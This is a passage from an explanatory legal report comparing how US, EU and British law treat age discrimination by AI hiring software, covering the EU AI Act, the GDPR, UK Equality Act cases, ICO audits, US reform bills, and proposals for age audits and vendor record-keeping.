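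Colorado's position is less clear. Its first AI act, passed in 2024, would have required employers using high-risk systems to assess them every year for discrimination, including by age, and only the state's attorney general could have enforced it. The legislature delayed the act until 30 June 2026, then passed another, SB 26-189, in May 2026. Published summaries of the new act conflict, so employers and applicants in Colorado should rely on the enacted text to determine which of the 2024 duties survive. Connecticut also passed SB 5 in 2026.

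Where the rules are clearer, they compare as follows:

| Rule | Age covered | Applicants covered | Audit | Who sees the results | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | Yes | Required every year | The public, in summary | City consumer and worker department |
| California regulations, 2025 | Yes, from 40 | Yes | Not required, but testing counts in court | The state agency or a plaintiff, if they obtain them | Civil Rights Department and private suits |
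| Illinois HB 3773 | Yes, from 40 | Yes, on the better reading | Not required | Nobody, unless a case brings them out | Department of Human Rights and private suits |
| New Jersey discrimination law | Yes | Yes | Not required | Nobody, unless a case brings them out | Division on Civil Rights and private suits |
| New York State Human Rights Law | Yes | Yes | Not required | Nobody, unless a case brings them out | Division of Human Rights and private suits |

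## How European and British law treat the same problem

A rejected applicant in Chicago cannot use the ADEA to challenge a seven-year experience cap solely because it disproportionately excludes older people. She could bring that kind of claim in France or Britain, because European and British law clearly protect job applicants. She might still lose, and European law lets employers justify some explicit age limits that would be very hard to defend in the United States.

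### A directive that covers hiring

EU law on age discrimination at work is based on *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), which also covers religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. A directive requires governments to pass national laws, so an applicant sues under the law of her own country.

Article 3 applies the directive to access to employment, "including selection criteria and recruitment conditions", which settles the question that divided the judges in *Kleber*. The article also covers access to self-employment, so the iTutorGroup companies would have gained much less in Europe by arguing that their tutors were independent contractors.

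Article 2 bans direct discrimination, meaning less favourable treatment because of age. It also bans indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. This occurs when an apparently neutral rule "would put" people of a particular age at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary".

The directive has no minimum age, so it protects a 25-year-old as much as a 60-year-old. The American dispute over whether people over 50 can bring a separate claim therefore matters much less in Europe. But this broad protection also makes it riskier to correct biased software. Under *General Dynamics v. Cline*, an American employer may adjust its tool to advance more people over 50. In Europe, a younger applicant who lost her place as a result could claim direct discrimination, and the employer would have to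 justify the adjustment.

Article 6 lets states allow direct age discrimination that serves a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy or training objective, by appropriate and necessary means. Its examples include a minimum age or level of experience, and a maximum recruitment age based on the training a post requires or the need for a reasonable period of work before retirement. In *Vital Pérez* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that neither of these grounds for a maximum age justified a Spanish city's refusal to recruit local police officers over 30.

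### The seven-year cap in a European court

If Dale Kleber had applied for CareFusion's legal post in an EU country whose law follows the directive closely, that law would have covered him. The job description asked for three to seven years of relevant experience, and the seven-year cap is a selection criterion.

A court would then classify the claim. It looks like indirect discrimination, because the cap does not mention age and someone who qualified as a lawyer at 45 could meet it at 50. If messages showed that the company chose seven years to keep older lawyers out, Kleber could also allege direct discrimination.

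Next, Kleber would have to show that the cap disadvantages people of his age. The words "would put" in the directive allow a court to consider the likely effect, and the preamble leaves it to national law whether to require statistics. Kleber would hardly need any, since nearly every 58-year-old lawyer qualified more than seven years ago. An applicant who suspects that a model has learned to mark down long careers would have more difficulty showing a disadvantage, because nobody can find that rule by reading the model.

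Once Kleber had established facts that suggested discrimination, Article 10 would shift the burden of proof to the company. The company might answer, like the insurer in the earlier example, that people with long careers get bored and leave. Keeping staff is a legitimate aim, but the company would need evidence that the cap served it. It would also have to explain why it could not have asked candidates about their plans. Under European law, a milder alternative that worked could defeat the employer's defence because it would show that the cap was not necessary, whereas under the ADEA a better alternative is not a separate ground for winning.

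Without such evidence the company would probably lose. A 24-year-old could also challenge the three-year minimum but would be less likely to succeed, because Article 6 expressly mentions minimum experience. Any award to Kleber would depend on the country, because the directive requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties but leaves the amounts to each state.

### Discrimination without a victim

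A director of Feryn, a Belgian firm that installed doors, said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, although no rejected job seeker had come forward. According to Eurofound's *Landmark ECJ ruling discriminatory recruitment policies*, the claim failed at first, and the appeal court referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

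The European Court of Justice ruled that such a statement is direct discrimination even without an identifiable complainant, because it would discourage some people from applying and so hinder their access to work (*Arrêt de la Cour dans l'affaire C-54/07*, 2008). According to Crowell & Moring's *Public statements on non-recruitment of candidate employees of a foreign origin*, the statement also creates a presumption of a discriminatory hiring policy. The employer can rebut it by showing that its actual recruitment was different.

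*Feryn* concerned ethnic origin, which a separate directive covers. In 2020 the Court ruled on a case under the directive that covers both sexual orientation and age, about a lawyer in Italy who had said he would not hire gay people. Fontana reports in *Court states that not wanting to hire LGBTI persons can constitute discrimination* that the Court held national law may let an association claim damages even if nobody can identify a victim.

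These rulings could make it easier to challenge age-targeted job advertisements, which American plaintiffs have struggled to do for lack of standing. Where national law allows it, an equality body could sue over an advertisement shown only to people aged 25 to 36 without finding an older person who would otherwise have seen it.

The comparison with *Feryn* is imperfect because the director's remark discouraged people who heard it, while a hidden age limit discourages nobody. A court could still reason that hiding a vacancy from older people obstructs them more than a discouraging remark does. An equality body could also use Article 2(4), which treats an instruction to discriminate as discrimination, because an employer that enters an age range is telling the platform whom to leave out. That argument would not apply where a platform's delivery system skews the audience without any instruction,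 so the claim would have to be for indirect discrimination.

The employer could respond that it had run other advertisements for older people, or that Article 6 justified the limit. Some countries may not allow such a suit, because the directive only requires states to let associations act for a complainant who consents.

### What the AI Act will require of recruitment software

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates systems before anyone complains about them and places heavier duties on "high-risk" ones. In recruitment, these include systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, according to *The EU AI Act Gets a Practical Update* by Jobiqo, a company that sells software to job boards. The Act applies to providers, the companies that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's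 *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It therefore covers a Californian vendor with customers in Germany.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a hiring system to examine its training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take steps to detect and correct them. Because Directive 2000/78 prohibits age discrimination, the examination has to cover age, which an audit under New York City's Local Law 144 does not have to do. But the Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and the provider does not have to publish its results.

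The system must also record its operation automatically, and the employer must keep those logs for at least six months, compared with four years in California. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its output and override it, and the employer must assign trained people to do so. The employer must tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. Of these duties, this last one may help older applicants most, because few people sue over a score they don't know about.

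None of these duties binds employers or vendors yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

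The Act covers a system launched before the new date in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives vendors a reason to launch early. But hiring software changes often. In August 2026, Workday let a language model take over the final grading of candidates in HiredScore, and a similar change after the new date would probably count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

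An employer that breaches its duties under the EU AI Act will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*. The amended Article 77 may be more useful to applicants, because it lets public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain a system's documentation through the national market regulator, which can demand it from the vendor or employer. A Belgian equality body could see a vendor's bias analysis this way, whereas the plaintiffs in *Mobley* could not get Workday's tests because of attorney-client privilege.

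The main gap is that the duty to look for bias in the data falls on the vendor. The amendments recognise that employers can cause bias too and let them process sensitive data to test for it, but the provision "does not create any obligation" to run such tests. An employer's choice of cut-off score can widen a difference between age groups that looked small in the vendor's examination. Software that only applies rules a person typed in, such as a knockout question with a seven-year cap, falls outside the Act's definition of AI, though the directive still covers it.

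### Age is not special-category data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, forbids organisations to process "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma, in which the law bans discrimination on these grounds and discourages collecting the data, but developers are still expected to use it to audit their systems. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch article on this conflict, gives the example of an organisation that uses AI to select applicants from their letters, where the ban can hinder a check for bias against ethnic groups.

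Age is not one of the GDPR's special categories of personal data. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) points out that a 2015 draft omitted it, and the final text did not change this. An employer can therefore ask applicants for their year of birth under the ordinary rules. It needs a lawful basis, must explain the purpose, and should collect no more than it needs, which may mean an age band instead of a full date of birth.

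To test a high-risk system for ethnic bias with real applicants' data, a vendor will have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep the real data from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why it was necessary. The vendor can test for age bias without meeting these conditions, but they apply to a test of how older Black applicants fare, because that test also needs ethnicity data.

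The European ban on processing special-category data does not cover age, so an employer cannot cite it as the reason for having no record of applicants' ages. The employer may still prefer not to ask, because an applicant who gives her age and is then rejected may suspect that her age was the reason.

### Sections 13 and 19 of the Equality Act

Britain kept its discrimination law when it left the EU. The Equality Act 2010 covers employers' arrangements for deciding whom to hire, and its age provisions apply to any age group. Section 13 bans direct discrimination, but section 13(2) allows it for age if the employer can show that the treatment is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Section 19 uses the same words for the defence to indirect discrimination.

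The UK Supreme Court gives those words a stricter meaning in direct discrimination cases. In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), about a law firm partner who had to retire at 65, it held that the employer must have a social policy aim, such as sharing jobs between generations. A firm that excludes everyone over 50 therefore cannot rely solely on its own commercial convenience, whereas a firm that caps experience at seven years can give an ordinary business reason but must still show that the cap is proportionate.

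An employment tribunal has ruled on a limit much like CareFusion's cap. In *Rainbow v Milton Keynes Council* (2008), a school advertised for a teacher in the first five years of their career, and a 61-year-old teacher applied without success. The council argued that it could not afford an experienced teacher but gave too little evidence of this, and the tribunal found indirect age discrimination. The decision doesn't bind other tribunals, but it contrasts clearly with *Kleber*.

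*Essop v Home Office* (2017) matters more for software. The Home Office required staff seeking promotion to pass a general skills test. Candidates aged 35 or over passed at about 37% of the rate of younger candidates, and nobody could explain why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to explain the gap. They had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage. The employer could respond that a particular candidate had failed for some other reason, such as not finishing the paper. An applicant rejected by an opaque model could use the same reasoning if she had the pass rates, whereas under the ADEA she might also have to identify the feature of the model that caused the gap.

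Public employers have a further duty to consider how their practices affect equality. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* lists age among the characteristics this duty covers. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A council that buys a screening tool without asking how it treats older applicants would face a similar complaint.

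### What the Information Commissioner found

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools and agreed to take part. It made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part.

Many providers tested for bias, often using the American four-fifths rule as a minimum. That is an odd choice in Britain, where section 19 has no numerical threshold.

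The ICO also found that some providers estimated candidates' characteristics instead of asking, and could estimate age reliably only in broad bands. An audit based on such bands could miss a gap that begins at age 50. The ICO told providers to ask candidates directly, through an optional survey after the recruitment process. It warned that reusing equality data collected from new hires, an easy way to check estimated ages, would probably breach the rule against repurposing personal information.

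The regulator praised one provider, on privacy grounds, for collecting no more than ten years of job experience. The limit also removes much of what a model could learn about age, since a 58-year-old and a 35-year-old would both show a ten-year career.

The ICO turned to employers in its 2026 review. Most of their tools ended with an optional demographic question for monitoring bias, according to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that many employers still had not fully assessed whether their results were biased, and only a few regularly reviewed outcomes. One employer that graded candidates red, amber or green did not track how often it hired candidates graded red.

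The same review shows a disadvantage of leaving age off the special-category list. British law used to allow significant decisions made solely by software only with explicit consent, under a contract or where legislation authorised them. Since a 2025 amendment, those conditions apply only to decisions that rely on special-category data. A tool can now reject people using age-related data without meeting any of the conditions, although employers must still let candidates contest the decision. The ICO also considers that a yes-or-no screening question does not make a "decision", because it only enforces a fixed rule. On that view, candidates rejected by an experience cap set up as such a question would not even have the right to contest the rejection.

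### Whether the broader rights have led to cases

*Mobley*, the most prominent lawsuit about hiring software and age, was brought in the United States, although American law protects applicants less than European and British law does. European courts have come close to the question it raises but have not answered it.

In 2009 Nils Kratzer, a lawyer and former manager, applied to the German insurer R+V for a trainee post that required a recent degree. When he was rejected, he demanded €14,000 for age discrimination. R+V replied that the rejection had been sent automatically and unintentionally, and invited him to an interview, which he declined. The European Court of Justice held in *Kratzer* (2016) that the directive does not protect someone who applies only in order to claim compensation. It therefore did not have to decide whether the degree requirement discriminated by age.

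In December 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, found that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders discriminated indirectly, because it marked down people who missed a shift regardless of whether they had been on strike. Trade unions brought the claim under the Italian law that implements Directive 2000/78. The case did not concern age or hiring, but it shows that the directive's rules can apply to an algorithm and that an organisation can bring the claim.

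Legal rights do not necessarily give applicants the evidence they need to bring a claim. The ICO found that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too vague to tell candidates how software had processed their data, so a rejected applicant may have no reason to suspect age discrimination. British tribunals can award uncapped compensation, including for hurt feelings, but each applicant has to bring a separate claim, and there is no equivalent of the notices in *Mobley* inviting thousands of others to join.

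Regulators have not filled this gap either. The ICO's 2026 review examined employers' processes, not outcomes or actual harm, so it could not show how many older people the tools had rejected. In the EU, the duty to examine recruitment software for age bias is still a year from taking effect.

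## Proposals to make hiring software answerable to older applicants

European and British applicants have a clear right to sue but little evidence to support a claim. In the United States, the right to sue depends on the court, so reformers have to address that as well as the lack of evidence.

### Adding applicants to the statute

In the U.S. Congress, the *Protect Older Job Applicants Act of 2025* would add "or applicants for employment" after "employees" in section 4(a)(2), and "or as an applicant for employment" after "employee". The second phrase changes the closing words about status, on which the *Kleber* majority relied. The first is also needed because an employer could otherwise argue that screening outside applicants does not classify its employees.

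Representative Sylvia Garcia, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Protect Older Job Applicants (POJA) Act in September 2025 with 13 co-sponsors, including the Republicans María Elvira Salazar and Jay Obernolte. AARP and the National Council on Aging support it (Rep. Sylvia Garcia's office, *Congresswoman Sylvia Garcia Leads Bipartisan Push to Protect Older Job Applicants*, 2025). The House passed an earlier version by 224 votes to 200 in November 2021, but it never became law (AARP, *House Votes to Protect Older Job Applicants From Discrimination*). The current bill went to committee the day Garcia introduced it, and Congress Docket's *POJA Act of 2025* lists no action since. It will almost certainly lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

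The bill does not mention software vendors, so courts would still have to decide whether a company like Workday is an employer's agent. It also has no clause on pending cases. Courts usually presume that a new statute applies only to later conduct, so people already rejected might gain nothing unless a judge accepted that the bill merely clarified the law. The bill would require the EEOC to count the age claims that applicants have filed since 2015, but the count would leave out applicants who never filed because they didn't suspect discrimination.

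Opponents say the bill would endanger ordinary recruiting. In the 2021 debate, the Virginia Republican Bob Good called it a payout for trial lawyers and argued that it would make college job fairs, internships and job-board listings legally suspect, because the people they reach tend to be young (Congressional Record, *Protect Older Job Applicants Act of 2021*, 2021). Republicans had already tried to exempt each of these practices when the employer did not intend to discriminate, but they lost every vote (House Committee on Education and Labor, *Protect Older Job Applicants Act of 2021*, 2021). These exemptions would have undone the bill for those practices, since an applicant who can prove intent doesn't need a disparate-impact claim.

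Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, replied that employers could still recruit wherever they liked if they had a reasonable factor other than age, such as a larger pool of trained people on a campus. She added that Title VII had allowed similar claims for decades without ending campus recruiting. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because experience and student status track age far more closely than they track race or sex. She also overstated the number of circuits where applicants could already sue, which she put at nine of eleven. The committee's own report counted at least five, and the five cases it listed came from only four circuits.

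Experience limits are the hardest case for the bill's supporters, and the committee used a cap on years of experience as its example of a harmful neutral rule. An employer filling a junior post may have sound reasons for a cap, such as low pay or a wish to train someone from the start. Under the bill, the employer would have to show that those reasons were real, which the council in the British case *Rainbow* failed to do. But the employer would need to meet only the ADEA's easier defence.

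Another Republican, Fred Keller, cited figures showing that employment among people aged 65 and over tripled between 1988 and 2018. The increase is a poor measure of hiring, because it partly reflects a larger older population and includes people who kept the jobs they had.

The bill's supporters have also given employers an argument. Garcia told the House in 2021 that "older job applicants are not protected" by the current Act, which is roughly what Workday argues. AARP, which backs the bill, told Judge Lin that applicants can win without an amendment. Garcia also said the bill only clarifies the law, which would make the two positions compatible, but a judge who already leans towards *Kleber* could quote her first remark.

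### Loosening the rule in *Gross*

A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act*, would let a claimant establish intentional discrimination by showing that age was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also played a part. If the employer then proved that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court could order it to stop discriminating and award the claimant legal fees, but could not award damages or order the employer to hire her.

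Senators Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Jack Gross's home state of Iowa, lead the bill in the Senate. Its House leaders include Bobby Scott, a Democrat, and Glenn Grothman, a Republican, according to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Reintroduced to Protect Older Workers from Age Discrimination* (2025). Members of Congress have introduced versions of the bill repeatedly since 2009. HR Dive reported that the 2021 version passed the House but not the Senate. LegiScan's *Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act of 2025* shows no progress on the current House bill since its referral to committee in May 2025.

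In the earlier example, a tool takes six points off for a 1990 degree, and an applicant scores 41 when she needs 60. She would have failed without the penalty, so under *Gross* she loses. Under the bill, she could get a court order against the penalty if she proved that somebody chose it because of age. The employer could also have to pay her lawyers, as employers have under Title VII since 1991, though it might object that she lost nothing. The bill would do little about a penalty that a model learned by itself, because an applicant would still have to prove a motive.

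*Senator Gillibrand Introduces Bipartisan Legislation To Allow Victims Of Age Discrimination* (2025), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, describes a bill that would invalidate clauses forcing age claims into private arbitration, so that people who signed them could still sue. Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it with Republicans Lindsey Graham and Chuck Grassley and fellow Democrat Dick Durbin.

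### Whether liability would deter useful tools

Vendors may argue that liability as agents would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and outside recruiters have survived such liability for decades, and that Workday already negotiates who bears legal costs in its contracts with more than 10,000 customers.

The comparison between software vendors and staffing agencies is weaker on scale. A recruiter who dislikes older people harms the applicants she handles, while one faulty model can affect applicants at thousands of companies and lead to a collective action too large for any contract to cover. But a vendor can fix its model once for everyone, while a staffing agency can't correct all its recruiters at once.

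The best argument against liability is that employers might abandon software and return to human recruiters. Older applicants would not necessarily do better, since recruiters often prefer younger candidates too. This is a good reason to reward vendors for testing and fixing their tools, but not to exempt them from liability, because they would then have less reason to find out which tools are better than human recruiters.

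### The case for audits and the case against relying on them

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, thinks lawsuits by workers should not be the main remedy, because workers can seldom get the information they need. According to The Regulatory Review's *Combatting Discrimination in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), she wants legislatures to make companies audit their own hiring systems and confirm that the predictions are accurate. The accuracy check would also catch a tool that scores people at random. She would add outside auditors who promise not to reveal vendors' trade secrets.

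New York City's experience has made researchers more sceptical. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that Local Law 144 had failed to create an effective audit regime. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits published by November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and including those applicants could often have made a tool fail the four-fifths rule.

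*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), from an organisation that develops auditing software, warns that measuring the wrong things makes developers pay for "compliance exercises" that do not improve their systems. When a company uses a weak audit to look fair, critics call it audit washing.

A weak audit could harm older applicants as well as waste money. Under the EEOC's regulation, assessing the effect on older workers counts in an employer's favour. A vendor that compared only people over and under 40 could therefore cite its audit when defending a tool that rejects people over 50. Legislators could prevent this by specifying that passing an audit is not a defence in itself, and by giving credit only for good tests, as California's regulations do.

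The main audit proposals address different failures:

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | What it would miss | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include age in required audits | Published figures that leave out age | Employers that decide the law does not cover them | Most employers hold no ages |
| Give independent auditors access to live systems | Vendors that choose the data or test an old version | Decisions that recruiters make afterwards | Trade secrets and applicants' privacy |
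| Publish the results | Results that stay in company files | Whatever the required measure leaves out | Companies may test less or avoid the law |
| Let outsiders send test applications | Missing records of real applicants' ages | How many real people lose interviews | Vendors may forbid it or detect it |

Adding age to New York City's Local Law 144 would be the simplest change. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying had helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law. But if the city added age without saying where the data should come from, many audits would probably report applicants' ages as unknown.

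*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out audit criteria that cover governance and risk assessment as well as the impact ratio. It explains that Local Law 144 excludes auditors who helped to build, use or distribute a tool, or who have a financial interest in the companies involved. These exclusions are not enough to make auditors independent, because the company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants repeat business could pick whichever data give the best figures. A regulator could remove much of that temptation by assigning the auditor and drawing the sample itself.

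Published audits also need to stay available, because an applicant who looks into a 2024 rejection two years later needs the audit from 2024. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before they had saved a copy, and the city seems to keep no public collection. The researchers recommend a central archive and a standard format.

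Test applications are the best immediate option for older applicants because they need no one's age records. A legislature could require vendors to give accredited testers a copy of the software with a customer's real settings. Testers would then send a few applications through the live system to check that it behaved like the copy, without sending recruiters many invented candidates.

States look more likely than Congress to try these proposals. In November 2026, New Jersey legislators were considering four bills on AI in employment, housing and insurance decisions (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*).

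### What an adequate age audit would specify

Local Law 144's rules leave auditors much discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, and that results can vary greatly depending on how the test data is built. An age standard would have to specify both the scope of the audit and how to build the test data.

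Audit rules could fix the age groups before anyone sees the results, so that neither side could choose a cut-off that suits its case. Comparing people under 40 with everyone aged 40 and over, 50 and over, and 60 and over would reveal a gap that begins at 50, and would fit the open-ended groups that *Karlo* allows.

The standard would also specify which hiring stages to audit. The auditor should measure every step at which the software affects who advances, using each employer's actual cut-off and comparing applicants within each type of job. A vendor's average across all its customers could appear beside those figures but not replace them.

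The minimum sample for an audit should depend on how selective the tool is. If a tool advances 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones, exactly four-fifths the rate, an auditor needs about 850 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it advances 10% and 8%, the auditor needs about 3,200 in each group. An auditor with fewer people should report that the sample was too small to tell. Local Law 144's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the city applied that exclusion to age, it could remove most people over 65 from the figures, so the standard should set a minimum number of people rather than a minimum share.

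The audit would also state where the ages came from, how many were missing, and how much the result could change if the applicants whose ages were missing had done unusually well or badly.

### Asking applicants for their year of birth

Applicants themselves are the most accurate source of age data for an audit, provided that neither the recruiter nor the scoring software has access to their answers. *Congresswoman Sylvia Garcia Files Legislation to Protect Older American Job Applicants* (2020), from Garcia's office, describes an early version of the bill that would have barred employers from asking for an age or date of birth until a person had applied. An audit would still be possible under that rule, because the employer could ask all applicants their age after they applied.

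Garcia had good reason to want the question off the main form. In the 2021 debate, she described a 75-year-old Californian named Rebecca who could not apply for a job online because the menu of birth years did not go back far enough.

Ajunwa has also proposed separating demographic data. For age, the auditor could hold the birth years and release only totals to the employer. Many applicants might still withhold their birth years. Most pymetrics applicants did not report their race, and an older person who has just been rejected has little reason to trust the company with her age. The auditor could use graduation dates to check whether applicants who gave their birth years fared similarly to those who did not.

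### What vendors should keep

Applicants can rerun their applications only if vendors keep old versions of their hiring software. California's four-year record-keeping rule for employers is the nearest precedent for a federal duty on vendors. Under such a duty, vendors would keep each version of the model, along with the score, cut-off and date for every application.

Vendors would object to the cost of a record-keeping duty and to storing millions of people's data for years. The duty could exclude résumés, which make up most of the sensitive material. The ADEA already requires employers to keep applications for a year, and applicants often have their own copies. A vendor that kept only scores and model versions would hold much less data about each applicant, and an applicant's expert could still resubmit the résumé to the saved model. Vendors would also need to control the scores themselves,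 so that they could not respond to a court order, as Workday did, by saying that their customers own the records.

### A duty to look for a fairer model

Congress could also add to the ADEA the Title VII rule that lets a claimant win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The rule would suit software better than it suits a written test, because a developer can train many models on the same data and compare them before choosing one.

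Employers would object that the search for a fairer model could go on indefinitely and that a fairer model may be less accurate. The second point has some support from Bone and colleagues, who found that age bias and accuracy increased together as one model was trained. A workable duty would therefore require the developer to compare a set number of models, record the age gap of each, and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that predicted job performance about equally well.

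### Tests that nobody dares to run

Applicants would gain most from seeing the bias tests that vendors already run. Judge Beeler's ruling protects Workday's tests from disclosure because the company's lawyers directed them. A legislature could narrow that protection, for instance by requiring any company that advertises its bias testing to produce the results in court.

The obvious risk is that vendors would stop testing. A bad result in a vendor's files could help to double a damages award, so a cautious lawyer might well advise against testing. The risk is smaller where the law requires the audit, because the vendor can't decline to test and would struggle to claim that a compulsory report is legal advice. It is greatest for voluntary experiments, such as changing the graduation date on otherwise identical résumés.

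Lending law offers a compromise. In 1996 Congress gave lenders a privilege for voluntary self-tests, such as sending matched pairs of testers posing as borrowers to their own branches. A lender keeps the privilege only if it acts to correct any likely violation it finds, and loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. The privilege does not cover the records of real loans.

Under a similar rule for hiring, a vendor could keep its graduation-date test secret if it removed the penalty the test revealed, but it would have to hand over real applicants' pass rates by age. Applicants the tool had already rejected would lose some of their best evidence, although their expert could repeat the test if the vendor had to keep the old version. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for getting vendors to run the test at all, as long as they must also keep old versions.
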